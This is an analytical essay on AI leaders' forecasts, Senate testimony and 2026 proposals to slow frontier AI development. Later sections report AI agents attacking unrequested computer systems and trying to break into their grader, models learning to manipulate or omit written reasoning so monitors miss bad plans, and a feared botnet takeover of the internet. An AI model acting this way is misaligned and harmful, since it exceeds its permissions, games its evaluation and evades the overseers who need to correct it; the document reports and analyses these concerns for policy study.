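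Suppose the capability of a company's best system follows the faster-than-exponential curve from the earlier example, x = 1/(1 − 0.5t), and the company releases a new system every six months.

| Release date (years) | Capability | Increase since the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 100% |

The curve has no jumps before it blows up at year 2, the next release date, yet each system is a poorer guide to its successor than the previous system was. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. OpenAI's argument therefore depends more on how much each system differs from the last than on whether the underlying curve is smooth.

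The MIRI piece also gives a reason lessons might not carry over. Developers often train models by having people judge their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than they are, so its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

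### OpenAI's reply in its own text

OpenAI anticipated much of this criticism in the March 2025 document. It wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms", and warned against assuming that current training methods will produce safe behaviour by default. It wants safety methods that improve as models become more capable. One possibility is using AI to help make more powerful AI safe, which OpenAI concedes is "not yet proven".

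OpenAI addressed the burden of proof by writing that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. If a model became too dangerous to release widely, the company might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model had produced instead of the model itself. OpenAI also said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

These admissions make the argument more modest and easier to defend. Deployment is one source of evidence among several, and it is less useful the more the next system differs from the current one. But the argument no longer supports the general claim that deployment aids safety in a continuous world. OpenAI was already describing its newest models, which reason step by step before they answer, as a "new paradigm", so by its own standard, lessons from earlier models were not definitive for the ones it was then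 releasing.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that the gradual picture also suits a company that earns money by releasing products. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deploys its models mainly for business reasons, and that safety happens to favor the same choice for now. If he is right, OpenAI's commitment to safety will only really be tested when safety and business interests conflict.

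### Two schools of thought in November 2025

Eight months later, on 6 November, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which makes recommendations for both a gradual and a very fast future. It begins with the trend that, in a few years, AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour. OpenAI expected that AI would soon do tasks that take days or weeks. It also expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. This forecast was far too cautious, since by October 2026 one of OpenAI's own models had produced results on 372 open mathematics problems.

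OpenAI then described two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a normal technology, like the printing press or the internet, and that society will have time to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen.

| | Normal-technology school | Superintelligence school |
|---|---|---|
| Can conventional policy cope? | Yes | Typical regulation will probably not achieve much |
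| Rules for today's AI | Few new burdens for most developers and almost all uses, and no "50-state patchwork" | Mostly the same |
| Role of government | Work with developers against misuse | Also coordinate across countries on bioterrorism and self-improving AI |
| Resilience | Essential | Essential |

The conclusion about new legislation hardly changes when the framing does, which suggests that the argument depends little on the framing. If AI is a normal technology, existing tools work well enough that today's systems need little more, and if superintelligence is coming, typical regulation cannot do much.

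Opposite reasons can support the same conclusion if each is right for its own case, but OpenAI's reason for the superintelligence case is weak. It argues that if society will struggle to adapt in the normal way, we should not expect typical regulation to do much. That follows only if regulation works by responding to harms after they appear. Regulators of medicines and aircraft require evidence of safety before anyone can sell the product. Altman's 2023 proposals for audits before release and standards for stopping a training run would work similarly. OpenAI even compares the shared safety standards it wants for AI companies to building codes, which are a familiar kind of regulation.

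A better argument would be that legislatures are too slow to keep detailed rules up to date with fast-moving AI. But this would support letting a capable agency change the rules quickly, rather than having few rules. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also doesn't depend on predictability. Fifty different sets of rules may be a nuisance however fast AI develops, but a single national law could solve that problem and still be strict.

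The framing does make a difference outside legislation. In the superintelligence case, OpenAI wants developers to work closely with the executive branches of several governments and with bodies such as their AI safety institutes. It says accountability to public institutions should come first, though achieving it may require new methods. Working with the executive branch fits the premise of rapid change, because agencies can usually act faster than legislatures. But agencies generally need a law to compel companies to act. Without one, the coordination OpenAI describes would depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

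OpenAI's strongest statements are in a general passage on safety. It wrote that developers should not release superintelligence until they can reliably control it and keep it in line with human intentions, and that research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. These statements could support very strict rules, but OpenAI did not say who should judge whether a system is under control, what evidence would justify a slowdown, or what would happen to a company that ignored the decision.

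Resilience is the recommendation that depends least on which school is right. OpenAI compares it to cybersecurity, where software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams reduced the risks of the internet to a level society could live with. The comparison is reassuring only if society can also recover from AI failures, which the superintelligence school doubts.

Critics continued to suspect that OpenAI's big ideas were a way to avoid binding rules. When the company published more policy proposals in April 2026, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called them "cover for regulatory nihilism" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's leaders meanwhile moved closer to the superintelligence school. Altman said in 2026 that he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, and in September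 an essay from OpenAI called for "extreme caution" and for measures beyond the company's own safeguards.

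## What AI company leaders told the public and what they told the Senate

Comparing AI company leaders' essays, where they choose the subject, with their Senate testimony, where senators choose it, shows whether the leaders change their framing or policy requests to suit the audience. The comparison is easiest for Sam Altman, who testified to the Senate in May 2023 and May 2025 and published an essay on many of the same subjects a month after the second hearing.

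The Judiciary Committee swore Altman in at its 2023 hearing, but the record of the Commerce Committee's 2025 hearing shows no oath at the opening. The difference matters less than it might seem because knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime either way, and Altman mostly gave the senators forecasts and opinions about policy, which are hard to prove false.

### A request for licensing, May 2023

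Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said in his opening statement that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He suggested that the United States require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to take a licence away, Altman said that it clearly should.

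He also supported independent audits and some form of international control, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He admitted the idea sounded naive, but thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to follow, because advanced AI depends on a limited supply of chips.

This proposal relied on the trend framing. Altman thought the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed their risks, so the licences were meant for the stronger models he expected to follow. The proposal also depended on officials being able to recognise a dangerous level of capability before a model reached the public.

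On employment, Altman used the surprise framing, saying that AI's effect on jobs was "very difficult to predict". He was still very optimistic that the jobs of the future would be better, reasoning that earlier technologies had led people to more ambitious and satisfying work. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who testified beside him, replied that past performance does not guarantee the future. So much optimism is hard to justify if the effect really is that unpredictable.

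Altman made his remarks on jobs after Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him for his biggest nightmare. Blumenthal had first quoted Altman's older statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus gave his own view on jobs, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not tell Blumenthal whether he still considered extinction a serious possibility.

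### Inside the companies and outside them

In September 2024 Helen Toner told another Senate hearing that people inside the leading AI companies talked about the technology very differently from people in policy circles. Toner, who worked at the Georgetown research centre CSET, had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. She therefore had inside knowledge and a past conflict with him.

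Toner (2024) explained in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that policymakers often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while AI companies' scientists and engineers treated it as a serious goal. Many of them thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it would take one to three. The researchers who built ChatGPT saw it as "just one stop along a road" they had followed for years, though outsiders might have seen it as a sudden leap.

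An event can therefore be part of a trend to the people behind it and a surprise to legislators, much as Taleb argued about black swans. Toner wanted to narrow this gap by requiring companies to report on their training data, tests, internal use of AI and accidents. She also asked for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability and public funding for research on measuring AI. She wanted Congress to prepare stricter oversight that it could introduce quickly if AI advanced quickly.

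She did not claim to know how fast that would be. Experts disagreed "wildly" about what to expect, and no neutral method could settle the disagreement. But billions of dollars were already going into building stronger systems because of the belief that progress would continue, whether or not anyone could measure the danger.

According to Toner, companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was still young. She replied that they kept building and releasing more capable systems without waiting for that science. Her reply shows that delaying regulation has a downside, but not that legislators would know which safety rules to write. Most of her proposals avoid this difficulty because they are meant to give the government better information.

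### Three scaling claims, May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Altman supported this confidence with three claims about scaling:

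1. Investing more in AI keeps making it more capable. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and the scaling laws behind this are "incredibly precise over many orders of magnitude".
2. The cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. Improving a model takes less and less time. Computers once needed about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, then five, and now one or two.

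The first claim is less encouraging to investors than it sounds, because if intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence requires ten times the resources of the last. Investment stays profitable only if AI's value to society also rises at least tenfold with each step. Altman said he believed this value was "super-exponential", meaning that each step multiplies it by more than the step before.

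| Resources | Intelligence | Value per unit of resources if each step multiplies value by 5 | If each step multiplies it by 10 | If the steps multiply it by 10, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 8 |

The economic case therefore depends on which of the last three columns is right, and scaling laws can't settle that because the precise ones concern quantities such as training loss. Altman nevertheless wrote that it "follows" from these laws that more investment will bring more benefits to society. That is true only if lower loss produces useful skills and people use those skills well. Toner had told the Senate that the science of measuring AI's progress and risks was extremely immature. She and Altman could both be right, since she was talking about capabilities and dangers and he was talking about scaling laws.

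To support the second claim, Altman cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a word or part of a word) between early 2023 and mid-2024. If prices had fallen tenfold a year, they would have dropped only about 20- to 30-fold over that period. His example was therefore unusually favourable, although it supports the direction of the trend.

The third claim describes acceleration. A faster-than-exponential process would produce shrinking intervals, but the intervals also depend on who writes the tests. Researchers who want to measure today's systems tend to choose problems slightly too hard for them, and AI will solve those problems sooner than a challenge someone set decades ago with no working system for comparison.

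Altman also predicted that OpenAI would release agents in 2025 that could do sophisticated software engineering and everyday tasks such as booking a doctor's appointment. He said AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 by designing experiments in climate, health and national security, and that robots could extend the gains to physical work in 2027. The most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics, a field he had not listed.

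He went straight from these trends to a request for more infrastructure. He argued that more capable AI would attract more use and so require more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, "and we need a lot more of it." He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States, and a programme in which other countries would invest in Stargate and get help with their own data centres. In answers recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he asked for faster permits, more electricity, entry for skilled foreign researchers and competitive rules on training data. He said he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy.

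If the trends continue, people will probably want more data centres. But a trend that justifies building power stations years ahead is also a reason to train inspectors and develop safety tests just as early. Toner expected much the same progress and concluded that this safety work should start early.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, reported a "notable absence" of references to safety, compared with dozens in 2023. The contrast is real, but Altman did write that AGI would not reach its potential unless it was safe, and he said that OpenAI relentlessly tested its models by trying to make them misbehave.

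### What Altman said about approval and standards

At the 2025 hearing, Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous", according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz asks whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own systems.

The official record shows that Altman was answering a narrower question. Senator Ted Cruz had asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said that would be disastrous, but he did not reject testing by developers. Later in the hearing, when Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary independent evaluations, Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its staff might have missed.

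Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set AI standards. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. Cantwell's own transcript adds bracketed words that make the question about NIST supporting the development of standards, a smaller role than setting them. Altman told other senators that he was nervous about the government setting standards too early, but did not object to it officially adopting standards once the industry had worked them out.

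This resembles the argument Toner had described eight months earlier. It is also in tension with the written statement, in which progress was predictable enough to justify enormous investments. Altman could reply that engineers know how loss will fall but do not yet know which tests best reveal danger. That is a reasonable defence of waiting for better standards, but it weakens his inference from precise scaling laws to social benefits.

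Altman said no when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and he told Senator Cynthia Lummis that a single light-touch federal framework would be fine but that 50 different state regimes would slow companies down.

Altman's answer to Cruz is still the hardest statement to reconcile with his 2023 testimony. Requiring a company to get a licence before releasing a model is a form of prior government approval. Altman did not mention his earlier proposal or distinguish light licensing for the few most powerful models from a heavy process for all models, though someone could favour the first and oppose the second. He did tell Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works", but he explained little about why.

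Altman gave more weight to competition with China in 2025 than in 2023. His forecast does not explain his change of position, because he was at least as confident of rapid progress in 2025, and faster progress would make a threshold for dangerous models more useful. He said that OpenAI's products reached European users months late because of the approval process there, and that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Senator Eric Schmitt put the lead at two to six months for language models. If it is that short, a company could lose its advantage through a delay of a few months. Toner had judged in 2024 that China was far from poised to overtake the United States, and that well-targeted regulation need not slow American companies.

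Mowshowitz's less flattering explanation is that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a new political mood. Joe Biden was president during the first hearing and Donald Trump during the second. The timing fits his explanation, but it would also fit a sincere change of mind about China.

One of Altman's comparisons supports his earlier position better than his later one. He told Schatz that people boarding an aeroplane trust that it is safe, so they do not think about testing it themselves. They can trust it partly because regulators approve a new aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it.

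### One smooth curve

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog on 10 June 2025, about a month after the hearing. A singularity here is a period when technology advances so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next. Altman argued that living through it would probably feel manageable. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve".

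This is true of an exponential curve, whose percentage growth rate never changes, so no point on it is more dramatic than any other. But a faster-than-exponential curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, is also smooth until it goes to infinity, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee gentle progress.

Altman himself gave reasons to expect the steeper curve. He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected robots that build other robots and data centres that help build more data centres, and he wrote that technological progress would keep accelerating. The essay therefore describes progress both as a reassuring trend and as a feedback loop, which is less reassuring.

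Altman's written testimony in May described acceleration but did not mention self-improvement or say that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. He told Senator Tammy Duckworth that AI might at some point let scientists do a decade's work in a year. In the essay, he said almost the same about AI research itself, where a faster pace could feed back into the next generation of systems. He also told Senator Ted Budd that robots would eventually make chips and that the cost of AI would approach the cost of energy. These claims are part of the feedback argument, but he used them to argue for more power generation.

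The two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. The difference still matters to a legislator, because a self-reinforcing process may leave less time to respond than past progress suggests. Altman was otherwise consistent. His predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027 were nearly the same in both documents, and he told both audiences that some scientists considered themselves two or three times as productive with AI.

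He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, by which he meant guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, keeping it "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expected society to make mistakes along the way, but thought it was resilient and would adapt quickly.

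Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the first step names the problem without proposing a solution. He also doubts that past adaptation is a good guide, since people cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to compete. Altman's argument depends on errors remaining recoverable. The years from 2020 to 2025, which he says felt less strange than people would have expected, are weak evidence for this because no AI system then could have caused an irreversible worldwide disaster.

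Mowshowitz points out that the plan also conflicts with what Altman had told the Senate. In May, Altman told Senator Andy Kim, "we want the whole world on the U.S. stack", meaning American technology from chips to finished applications. He wanted this partly for the "leverage and the power" the United States gets when other countries use its products. Under such an arrangement, other countries could have plenty of access to superintelligence, but the United States would keep much of the control. Because the two statements were only a month apart, they are closer to a real contradiction than the apparent conflict between smooth and accelerating progress.

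### Amodei's testimony and essays

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, at the second of its hearings on AI rules. Using the trend framing, he extrapolated from existing systems and saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for advanced AI, require tests and audits of powerful new models, and fund research on how to measure them.

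Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, was mostly about benefits. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Mowshowitz complained that the essay, like Altman's, dismissed the important concerns. But Amodei still talked about danger in public. Toner's testimony, from the month before, quotes his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation. The essay and his Senate testimony describe different consequences of the same expected progress.

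In January 2026 he returned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time adding a feedback process to the trend. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own within a year or two. Yet he recommended starting with transparency laws and chip export controls, and considered it untenable to stop or substantially slow the technology. This was a milder starting point than the mandatory testing he had proposed in 2023, although he now described a more dangerous process. He argued that badly designed rules do damage of their own, so legislators should begin modestly and go further as evidence of danger grows. This approach works only if the evidence arrives early enough for legislators to act on it.

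### OpenAI's proposals of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on how society should prepare for superintelligence. Its ideas included public wealth funds, shorter working weeks, audits of AI systems and incident reporting, according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026). Altman compared the package to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. OpenAI called it a "starting point for discussion" that others could refine, challenge or choose from through the democratic process.

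Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made his charge of "regulatory nihilism" on the grounds that changes this large take years of political work and will not happen just because a company proposes them. Unless OpenAI did that work, he argued, the paper would be public relations that made the company look constructive while leaving it unconstrained. He suggested that the industry spend its lobbying money on promoting the agenda instead.

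Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, cited Brockman's political donations as a reason for suspicion. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Bores was the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin had accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode, but he called the paper a real improvement on earlier ones and praised its ideas on audits and incident reporting.

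Other readers gave OpenAI partial credit. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, agreed that governments were behind, but warned that OpenAI had helped define the constraints it would operate under. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that most of the ideas had already come up in the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024, and that a mechanism for carrying them out was missing.

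A better test of Leicht's charge would be whether OpenAI supports specific bills that turn its proposals on audits and incident reporting into legal requirements. A vague paper does not prove bad faith, and Brockman's donations are not the same as company policy.

### Framings and requests compared

| Date | Speaker and audience | Framing | Policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Senate | Trend in capabilities, surprise about jobs | Licences and tests above a capability threshold |
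| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate | Trend toward biological danger within two or three years | Testing and audits, secure supply chain, research on measurement |
| September 2024 | Toner, Senate | Trend of uncertain speed | Transparency, audits and preparation for stricter oversight |
| October 2024 | Amodei, public | Trend toward very large benefits | Cooperation among democracies to keep their lead in AI |
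| May 2025 | Altman, Senate | Precise and accelerating trend | Energy, chips and data centres, with light federal rules |
| June 2025 | Altman, public | Smooth trend with feedback | Solve alignment, then distribute superintelligence widely |
| January 2026 | Amodei, public | Trend with feedback | Transparency laws and chip export controls |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, public | Superintelligence is approaching | Economic reforms, audits and incident reporting |

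Nearly everyone in the table expected AI capabilities to keep rising, but their requests ranged from licences to power stations. The requests differ mainly because they made different assumptions about other questions, such as how close China is to catching up and how well officials can recognise a dangerous model.

The senators' questions also explain some of the differences. In 2023, Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare. In 2025, Senator Tim Sheehy asked the witnesses to say in five words or less what they needed from the government to win the AI race. The fairest comparison is therefore between the statements Altman prepared himself. He proposed licensing in his 2023 opening statement, before any senator had asked about it. In 2025, neither his written statement nor his opening remarks proposed a new rule for AI developers.

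## Self-improving AI and the 2026 proposals to slow development

During 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began to describe AI progress mainly as a feedback process in which AI was already helping to build its successors. By November, leaders of both companies were also proposing limits on their own industry. They called the policy "pacing", meaning that AI capabilities would keep growing, but more slowly, so that safety work could keep up.

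In January, Dario Amodei considered it untenable to stop or substantially slow AI. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still used the trend framing and worried mainly that AI was moving much faster than legislation. He asked for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But in September he wrote that companies had to slow down.

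### Anthropic's evidence of June 2026

Anthropic set out its evidence in June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, had once criticised the use of AI forecasts to justify policy. Favaro and Clark reported that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Most of the other evidence came from inside the company.

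| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How much Claude sped up a small AI training program | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

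The last row covers only moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic picked 129 of these moments, and another Claude model judged the alternatives. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

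These results suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. Anthropic admits this, but argues that most progress in AI comes from the routine work of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

How far this speeds up the whole process depends on the work that AI does not speed up. Computer scientists call the relation Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

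1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding made up four-sevenths of the work of building a model, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole process twice as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 2.33 times. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company also thinks the eightfold figure overstates the real gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude increased their output about fourfold, which Anthropic also thought somewhat high.

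Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they thought unlikely. AI could do most of the research while people still chose its direction, which they thought the evidence favored. Or AI could design its own successors while human researchers mostly checked the results. They could not rule out that people would fail to build the tools needed to tell which future was unfolding.

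In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This offer depended on an agreement that did not exist. The company pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

### METR's measurement of the speed-up

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI, then examined Anthropic's research. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

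METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR relied heavily on an index that combines the results of many tests.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
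| Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

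METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

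This is better evidence of feedback than a rising test score because it concerns the mechanism, but it does not show a runaway. If AI doubles the speed of research once and the speed then stays constant, progress follows a steeper trend. A runaway would require each generation of AI to speed up the next by enough to keep the growth rate rising, and METR had measured little more than one such increase. Narayanan and the technology writer Ramez Naam doubt that a runaway will happen.

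Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on removed material. The assessment is therefore better evidence than a company's word alone, but other researchers cannot redo the analysis.

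### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them.

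The two reasons strengthen each other. The incident did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for this timeline, so the incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way but much weaker evidence of how soon they could cause a disaster.

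His plan had three steps. Companies would first admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, as some banks admit government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

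Amodei said he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

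This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out the other uses of a delay. Governments could have spent 2023 and 2024 training inspectors and writing testing laws, neither of which required a deceptive model. Amodei himself lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing development now, and a delay in 2023 would have had the same benefit.

### The legislative proposals and Anthropic's own delay

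On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
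2. The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

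The fourth principle addresses the feedback process. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

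Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Parekh, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

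He still called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", which separates him from pause advocates who want one. But Anthropic was now slowing down somewhat without waiting for its competitors, which it had not offered to do in June.

### OpenAI's chief scientist on self-improvement

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI published figures on its own research at about the same time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that AI agents there were doing three days' work for every day that a human researcher did.

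Pachocki was also cautious because OpenAI was losing its best method of monitoring its models, which is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Staff can sometimes catch a bad plan in this reasoning before the model acts. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad plans there.

The method was becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any of it down.

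Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to become widely mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

At the same time, OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He distinguished what one company has to do in a race from what the research community should do together. He also planned to use an automated AI researcher to work on alignment.

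The most pointed criticism of this plan came from China. 虎嗅's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", 2026) objects that OpenAI would be using a system it cannot understand to solve the problem of not understanding such systems. The commentary concedes that scientists have often used instruments they did not fully understand. The objection is still serious here, because people would need an independent way to check the automated researcher's safety advice, and Pachocki had just explained that their main way of checking was getting worse.

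### OpenAI's proposed limits and the dispute over perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to measure how close companies were to dangerous capabilities. He suggested perplexity, which is the training loss in another form:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the loss. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of about 8, so it is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

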